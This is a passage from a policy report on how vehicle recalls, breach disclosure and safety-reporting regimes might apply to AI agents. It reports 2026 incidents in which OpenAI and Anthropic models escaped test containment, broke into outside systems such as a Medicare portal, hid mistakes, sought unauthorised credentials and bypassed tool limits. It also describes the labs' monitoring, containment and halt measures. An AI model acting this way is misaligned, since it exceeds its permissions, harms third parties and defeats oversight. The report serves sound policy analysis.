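| June 2026 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | Restricted freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving |

In each of Waymo's first four recalls, the filing recorded a repair that the company had already made. In July 2025, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation into collisions with gates, poles and similar objects, after Waymo had recalled the software. But the school bus recall has been much less successful.

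#### The school bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after the media reported that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo traced the fault to two features that worked badly together. Its software had long made cars get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

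*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October. All 3,067 cars had the update by 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, after it had finished the repair, and filed the recall on 10 December.

NHTSA opened its investigation two weeks before the committee's decision, so the investigation may have sped up the repair. But Waymo was already receiving traffic citations and says it found the first case through its own monitoring. The recall mainly added a public explanation and a date by which the problem was supposed to have ended.

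Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service because it believed its software update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

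The violations continued. The district's letter had listed 19, and the count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). One of these cases, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

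The repair had changed when the software would move the car off by itself, but it could not stop a person from wrongly telling the car to go. An AI agent that asks for approval before using a password would have the same weakness if the employee who approves the request cannot see whose password it is.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another violation on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the remedy.

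The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the repair lasted nearly a year. Suppose NHTSA knew of 100 incidents, 40 from before the repair and 60 from after it. With about nine months of school in the later period, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The comparison would be more favourable to Waymo if its fleet was growing, and less favourable if incidents were underreported.

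Waymo's violations continued until at least late March 2026. The company says it has received no citations since that month, which may reflect better software. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and police to act on it, so the public evidence does not settle whether the violations stopped then. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. The recall reached level 2, and NHTSA is still deciding whether the remedy was adequate.

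Some of the violations may be no worse than ordinary human driving. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was a Waymo car. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But an update can correct thousands of robotaxis at once, which is a good reason to hold them to a higher standard than human drivers.

#### Restrictions while the repair is unfinished

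The 2026 recalls used a different kind of remedy. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as interim measures for cars that drove into floodwater. It had not finished a repair when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May. NHTSA acknowledged the interim measures and told Waymo to describe the final remedy.

Waymo handled road closures in much the same way. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes reports of cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes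 11 times. The company still had no final repair and again kept the cars off freeways.

Barring Waymo's cars from freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes, however badly their software recognises traffic cones. The restriction resembles a permission limit on an AI agent. It also costs Waymo money every day because journeys take longer, which gives the company a reason to finish the repair. The restriction that Austin requested would have worked the same way during school hours.

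### Whether recalls make later products safer

The cases above concern the products that companies recalled. Two statistical studies examined whether recalls also change what a manufacturer does next.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared carmakers' voluntary recalls in the United States from 1966 to 1999 with involuntary ones, which followed government pressure, over the same period. Companies learned more from voluntary recalls, as measured by the fall in later involuntary recalls. They argue this is because a company under orders tends to look for a response that will satisfy the authority, while one that chooses to act is more likely to investigate the cause.

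If this applies to AI labs, forcing a lab to make a narrow repair should improve its next model less than the lab's own investigation would. Tesla's recall fits the explanation, since the company disputed the problem it was supposed to fix. But careful companies may be more likely both to recall voluntarily and to build better cars, so the voluntary recalls may not have caused the improvement. The measure also has a weakness, because a company can reduce its involuntary recalls by filing before NHTSA puts pressure on it, without making its cars any safer.

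The distinction between voluntary and forced recalls is also unclear. Tesla and Waymo both filed formally voluntary recalls while NHTSA was investigating them. Companies may volunteer because they face the threat of a forced recall, so the study does not support removing that threat.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) studied accidents as well as recalls for 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011, a total of 459 yearly observations. Makes that recalled more vehicles had fewer injuries and fewer recalls afterward, and better reliability explained part of the improvement. The link between recalls and reliability was stronger for companies whose models shared more components, and weaker for brands that already had a strong reputation for quality.

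The result about shared components is encouraging for AI, because a lab usually builds many products on one model. A lab that repairs the model after its coding agent misuses a password may also improve its customer service agent. The main doubt about the study is that a car make with an unusually bad year will probably do better afterwards even if the company learns nothing. Large recalls also cost companies money and reputation, so the study cannot separate the effect of those losses from the effect of the required repair.

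Neither study tested whether the recalled cars themselves became safe. The studies suggest that recalls can improve later products, but Tesla's and Waymo's experience is more relevant to whether a lab's first repair will work.

### What carries over to AI agents

Central software updates are the part of vehicle recalls that applies best to AI agents. Waymo took 18 days from approving its school bus repair to having it on every car. A lab that hosts an agent on its own computers could replace the software for all users within hours. But an update also introduced Waymo's fault, and a repair that depends on one model's training can disappear when the lab replaces the model. That is another reason to test an agent again after every change.

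Labs also resemble these companies in holding detailed data. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage and for weekly counts of warnings and of cars with the optional setting switched on. The equivalents for an AI agent would be the number of sessions and blocked actions, and the share of customers who had turned the safeguard off. An authority with these figures could tell whether incidents fell because the safeguard worked or because people used the agent less.

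Authorities can learn about a car crash more easily than about an AI agent's failure. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, and companies must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, even those that California's AI law would treat as minor. If an agent enters a database without permission, the only record may be a log that the lab controls, and the lab may have reasons not to share it.

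Having one developer makes repairs easier, but only if the developer also controls how people use the product. When a lab runs agents itself, it is in Waymo's position and can remove a permission from all of them. When it sells agents, its position is closer to Tesla's, because a customer may switch off a confirmation step or, as PocketOS did, give the agent a powerful access token. If the lab has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot update or withdraw the copies.

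American law has no defect standard for agents. The 1975 test of a "significant number of failures" could be adapted, and its treatment of foreseeable misuse would be useful because customers will predictably give agents too much access. But someone would have to decide how many failures are significant for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day. Vehicle law is also concerned with accidents, injury and death, so a deleted database would not be a safety defect under a direct copy of it.

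No American authority has a general power to make a lab repair a defective agent. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, but most agent failures are too small to count as one. For now, an American lab that pauses or repairs its agents after an incident does so largely by choice.

Proving that an agent has been repaired may also be harder. NHTSA's testers could cover a camera in two cars and compare when the warnings began. To reproduce an agent's failure, a tester needs the same model version, instructions and tools, and a copy of the websites as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may behave differently on each attempt. Waymo could trace its fault to a change in one software release, but a lab may find no such cause in a trained model. It may only be able to train against examples of the failure until the failure becomes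 rare.

Interim restrictions avoid much of this difficulty. An authority could require the lab to cut an agent off from outside systems without knowing why the agent used a stray password. The lab would then lose business until it had a working repair, as Waymo does while its cars stay off freeways.

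## What enforcement does to records and disclosure

NHTSA needed Tesla's counts of warnings and miles to judge the Autopilot repair. A lab that monitors its agents live collects similar evidence, which a regulator or a victim's lawyer can later use to prove a violation. In Arlen and Kraakman's model, companies monitor less if their own records make punishment more likely. Companies could also protect themselves by reporting so much that nobody can find the serious cases.

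### Investigations that nobody writes down

After a data breach, American companies often have a lawyer run the response, because legal privilege can keep communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for an expected lawsuit, out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and other specialists about how this affects security.

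None of the 23 lawyers always asked for a written final report on the breach, and about half normally told the investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers blamed two court decisions in 2020 that made them doubt whether privilege would cover such reports. One lawyer said the share of cases with a written report had since fallen from about 75% to at most 25%.

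Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One told them to use no adjectives or adverbs. Several kept recommendations out, because if a client followed only three of nine, the other six could be used against it in court after its next breach. Investigators complained that security teams then had no document to show managers when asking for money. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but one investigator pointed out that a client needs a written list to block 7,000 internet addresses.

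Some lawyers were more willing to have a report written if the company's security had been good. An authority that relied on such reports would therefore see a sample skewed toward companies with better security.

The lawyers were mainly worried about private lawsuits, so the study is weaker evidence about official penalties. Some asked for a report because the client had to satisfy a demanding regulator. Schwarcz and colleagues also caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is.

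Most interviewees thought companies would keep testing their security before a breach, because finding weaknesses was worth the legal risk. A lab would probably keep monitoring its agents for the same reason, but it might avoid writing down why an agent got past the monitor. It might also test a repair without publishing the result, which would leave it below level 3 on the four-level scale even if the repair worked.

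### Uber's second breach

Uber hid a breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating an earlier one. In 2014, a hacker found a login key in public code on GitHub, a site where developers store software, and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account and found similar keys. They took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people, according to *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025) puts the total number of people whose details the hackers stole at 57 million.

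Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about the company's data security. He and his colleagues tracked down the hackers who had stolen Uber's data, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Uber made the payment through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security weaknesses, and the agreement described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had exposed unencrypted files. In 2017, a new chief executive discovered the truth, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

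The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one that required more reporting. A jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security officer, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

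The FTC's investigation gave Uber a reason to hide the second breach. Sullivan's team knew the news would "play very badly" after what he had told the agency. The investigation also hadn't stopped Uber from leaving powerful keys in its code, the same kind of mistake that let PocketOS's agent delete a database.

One case can't show how often companies conceal breaches, because successful concealment never reaches a court. The conviction probably gives security chiefs a stronger reason to report breaches than a fine on the company would, because it shows that they can be punished personally.

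### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, when they suspect money laundering. Authorities can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models what happens next:

1. A transaction is either legitimate or money laundering.
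2. The bank pays to monitor it and receives a warning signal that is sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey how suspicious it is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors them and reports only those that trigger a warning, so investigators know where to look. If the fine is very high, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none. Society is then worse off than with no fine, because the bank still spends money on monitoring and reporting.

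The same calculation applies to a lab. Suppose its agents make 100,000 unusual logins a year, of which 1,000 are real breaches, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the breaches and 90% of the other logins. The monitor flags 10,800 logins, including 900 real breaches. If the lab reports only the flagged logins, one report in 12 concerns a real breach.

A login that the monitor clears still has a 0.11% chance of being a breach. If the authority discovers 5% of unreported breaches and each report costs $100 to prepare, a fine above about $1.8 million makes it cheaper for the lab to report the cleared logins too. Only one report in 100 would then concern a real breach. If reporting duties covered such logins, the lab would report selectively under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and report everything under a fine near the EU AI Act's maximum.

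American data from the early 2000s fit the model. Takáts (2006), in an earlier version of the paper, reports that FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the activity was suspicious. Filings kept growing, to more than 1.1 million in 2019, according to FinCEN's data.

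These trends don't prove that fines caused the problem. The September 2001 attacks changed banks' duties and prosecutors' priorities, and a report can help an investigation that ends in a different charge.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most countries, but fewer and better in the Netherlands. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to Dutch legal institutions and culture. Heavy fines can therefore lead to over-reporting, but authorities can avoid it.

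Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A lab could also attach the agent's log and the monitor's confidence to each report. The authority could then read the most suspicious cases first, so the third step of the model would no longer hold.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American pilots can report their errors to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the flying rules, first tried to collect such reports itself. From 1968 to 1971, it gave immunity to pilots who reported near collisions, according to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). It started a broader programme in 1975, after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people.

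The 1975 programme also offered immunity, but it achieved little because pilots' organisations distrusted the FAA. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near collisions. NASA took over in 1976 as an "honest broker", and the organisations agreed to support the programme. The offer of immunity had hardly changed, so having NASA receive the reports instead of the FAA probably made much of the difference. But the organisations had also won other changes, such as the removal of airlines' names from the database.

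Reports later grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Growth in air travel may explain part of that, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. But some reports led to repairs. One alert prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in wet weather.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension by meeting four conditions:

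- The pilot reports to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation and investigate it using evidence from other sources. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The second condition is also stricter than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* describes a pilot who lost the waiver without having broken the rule deliberately.

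The original terms were more generous, because one person's timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end what he called "blanket immunity", which the agency believed kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Pilots' groups objected, and Bond accepted a compromise. In a review that year, the FAA was largely negative about whether the programme had made flying safer, while the pilots and the rest of the industry pointed to significant benefits.

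### Which notification duties seem to work

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024), a study of identity theft, also estimated the effects of more specific duties. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of states that had not.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Let victims sue | −3.4% |
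| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notify within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| Disclose even breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The estimate for fixed deadlines, most of which were 45, 60 or 90 days, is one of the least certain, because the states that adopted them and the comparison states matched relatively poorly before the laws changed. The FTC's data also include only reported identity theft, and Kesari describes earlier research on these laws as conflicting.

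The increase in the last row is odd, since a notice about a harmless breach shouldn't cause identity theft. Kesari found little support for the explanation that more notices led more victims to complain. Another possible explanation is that people who receive many pointless warnings ignore the important one, as in Takáts's model. For AI agents, that possibility is a reason to report minor incidents to a regulator and reserve public warnings for serious ones.

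### A reporting duty for labs

A lab will report an incident voluntarily only if reporting costs it less than hiding the incident. The imaginary lab from the economic analysis faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, and authorities punish 30% of incidents, so hiding an incident costs it an average of $360 million. The lab would report if authorities fined it slightly less than $360 million for a reported incident and $1.2 billion for a hidden one.

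This discount would hardly weaken deterrence. The lab would pay a smaller fine, but it would pay after every incident instead of after 30% of them. The safeguard prevents 0.06 incidents a year, so it would still save the lab about $21.6 million. The authority would also learn about every incident that the lab knew of.

Waiving the fine completely would also make the lab report, but the safeguard would then save it nothing in fines. This is the best reason not to copy the aviation programme in full. Even without fines, pilots have a reason to avoid repeating a dangerous mistake, because they may die the next time, whereas a lab may suffer no direct harm when its agent enters somebody else's database.

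Fear of publicity can discourage a lab from reporting an incident more than the fine does. Suppose the lab would lose $50 million in business if customers heard about the incident, and the fine is SB 53's maximum of $1 million. A public report costs the lab $50 million even if the authority waives the fine. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the incident costs an average of $15.3 million (30% of $51 million). The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed about $117 million to make a public report worthwhile. If the lab could report confidentially, the existing $1 million penalty would be enough.

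Confidentiality is harder to provide for labs than for pilots, because there are so few labs that readers could often guess which one had reported. The authority could instead delay publication until the lab had repaired the failure. Anyone whose data or systems the agent had affected would still need to know at once, so that a hospital, for example, could change a password the agent had used.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose letting companies keep their analysis of a breach out of lawsuits, even after sharing it with regulators or insurers. In return, companies would have wider reporting duties, and one version of the proposal would require them to preserve logs and other raw evidence for victims' lawyers. If the same rules applied to AI agents, engineers could write frankly about why a safeguard failed, and a patient could still obtain the log that showed the agent opening the database.

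The deadline could have two stages, such as 10 days for a short notice and 60 days for an explanation of the cause. Both periods should start when the lab knew or should have known about the incident, as they do for pilots. If they started only on discovery, labs would have a reason to leave alerts unread. OpenAI and Anthropic each took at least two months to tell authorities about some of their agents' incidents in 2026.

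The authority could waive the fine for near misses, reduce it for incidents that caused harm, and charge it in full if the same failure had happened before. It could also withhold the reduction until the lab's repair had passed an independent test. Otherwise a lab could earn the reduction with a well-written report, which is the weakness Krawiec criticised.

The largest penalties should be for deliberate concealment, such as deleting logs, misleading investigators or paying for silence. Cruise's fines for its incomplete account of the San Francisco crash totalled only about $2.1 million. Sullivan's conviction shows that individuals can also be punished for concealment. But if the authority imposed equally severe penalties for every unreported login that later proved harmful, labs would have the same reason as banks to report everything.

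## What labs changed after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia began asking questions, and both labs announced new runtime safeguards. No earlier case is as relevant to forecasting how penalties would change labs' safety practice. But OpenAI announced its most expensive changes in August, before the FTC had confirmed an investigation or the European Commission had asked for information, so enforcement may explain only some of the changes.

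### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Official action | Change announced by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare data portal | – | – |
| July | OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | – | – |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that Claude entered outside systems during tests | – | – |
| Summer | – | The FTC opens an investigation | – |
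| 18 August | – | – | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause, holds back its largest planned run and tightens containment |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells Services Australia about the Medicare breach | – | – |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | – | OpenAI sets itself deadlines for disclosure |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training reaches the internet | – | OpenAI pauses its most capable models until 1 October |
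| 28 September | – | – | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety documentation |
| 6 October | – | An Australian parliamentary committee questions both labs | OpenAI describes immediate reporting and an "immediate intervention" system |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses unintended actions on real websites | – | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Mid-October | – | The FTC demands documents, and the European Commission requests information | – |
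| 26 October | – | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic's executives | – |
| 9 November | – | – | OpenAI announces a central system for halting models |
| 18 November | – | – | OpenAI sets out its controls, including frontier training without internet access |
| 4 December | – | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal cases | – |

None of these official steps is formal action as the forecasting question defines it.

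### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure that ability fully. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

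OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the incident, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

The Medicare breach happened earlier but took longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said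 it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but a duty to report quickly also requires someone in government to be ready to receive the report.

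On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet and exchanged messages between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, 11 months before the public learned about it.

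Anthropic's July disclosure concerned attacks on three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four other kinds of behaviour that the company considers much less serious. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

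Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names the public has only Anthropic's word that Claude did little harm.

### What authorities have asked for

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it about two weeks before the subpoenas became public, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according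 to a person familiar with the investigation cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case, like most of its earlier AI cases. A lab could settle such a case without changing its agents. The documents about incidents and safeguards would be more useful for an unfairness case, which could produce an order about what agents may access. But the FTC may struggle to show that consumers were injured when the agents broke into the systems of a company and a foreign government.

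The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the same day Anthropic pitched its share offering (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An investigation can become expensive for a lab before it produces a finding, if investors respond by offering less for the lab's shares.

The European Commission asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings against both labs could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the labs' replies. Its AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August.

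The Commission's main difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. It could argue that the labs failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) have questioned whether the act covers such research. If the labs win this argument, the Commission could fine a company over a finished model but not over a more dangerous one still in testing.

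Australia's government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Both labs declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, but they appeared before a parliamentary committee five days later. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised during that appearance. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have told government officials directly.

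Data protection authorities have pointed to existing law. Britain's regulator warned that companies remain responsible for personal data when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, worries that AI companies calling for new rules don't know how far existing ones apply to them.

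### SB 53 in practice

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that California had been wrong to choose SB 53 over the stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

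In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such request from a major lab. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

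That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but it would not cover an agent that submits a false form on a government website, or one that deletes a company's database without reading it, as PocketOS's agent did. A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable, but California could add destructive actions without requiring a report on every odd login.

OpenAI had announced wider monitoring of its own models three days before making the request, so the amendment might require little new work from it while making its rivals do the same monitoring. The proposal can still have merit, because a safeguard is less of a competitive disadvantage when every lab must adopt it. In its policy paper, OpenAI goes further and asks governments to require deployers and users, as well as model developers, to secure the systems they control. Under such a rule, deployers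 and users would share responsibility for a breach with the lab whose model caused it.

#### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has already broken SB 53 at least three times. The dispute concerns the law's requirement that companies follow their own published frameworks. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

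*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the allegation. OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its published safety reports don't give a tier for any of them.

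OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older set of internal rules that it calls the foundation of its approach, and had published the results. The Midas Project answers that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident illustrated.

The Midas Project has the better argument on the published record, since an assessment under one framework does not obviously fulfil a promise made in another. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and the outcome would then depend on exactly what it had promised to publish. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. OpenAI could also end the dispute by publishing a table of tiers, which would be level 1 on the four-level scale unless a high tier required it to add a safeguard.

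Labs may also respond to the allegation by promising less, since OpenAI exposed itself by writing a fairly specific framework. OpenAI also notes in that framework that its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires. A company with two documents can put its strictest promises in the one it did not write for regulators, although a court might still hold OpenAI to both.

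#### Who checks the labs' claims

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

The events of 2026 support both recommendations. Mandatory reports would have told the state nothing about Hugging Face, and it was a nonprofit that noticed the missing tiers, by reading public documents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one member of the writing group now at Anthropic, another at California's emergency services office, and an adviser at OpenAI. This is a reason to read the favourable parts of their assessment with some care, but their recommendations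 would increase scrutiny of the labs.

### What the labs changed and what outsiders can verify

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to cover more of its models' tool use.

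By November, OpenAI had reorganised its research systems around containment. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three separate boundaries. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm during research.

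| Change | Type of control | What outsiders can verify | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Temporary stop | Very little, since training is invisible from outside | 1 |
| OpenAI's frontier training without internet access | Containment | Nothing directly | 1 |
| OpenAI's monitoring of all frontier models in research | Live monitoring | Response times that OpenAI published for one incident | 1 |
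| OpenAI's 35-second halt | Automatic halt | OpenAI's description and stated time | 1 |
| OpenAI's safety documentation for training | Document | The published guidelines | 1 |
| OpenAI's disclosure deadlines | Document | Publication dates, but not when OpenAI discovered each incident | 1 |
| Anthropic's evaluations without live internet access | Containment | Nothing directly | 1 |

Every change is level 1, a harsh rating for measures that probably reduce the danger. The labs made these changes inside their own research systems, where outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI is closest to level 3 because it already runs the necessary tests, but it does not appear to have published the tests' method and results in enough detail for anyone to judge them.

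#### An unplanned test in September

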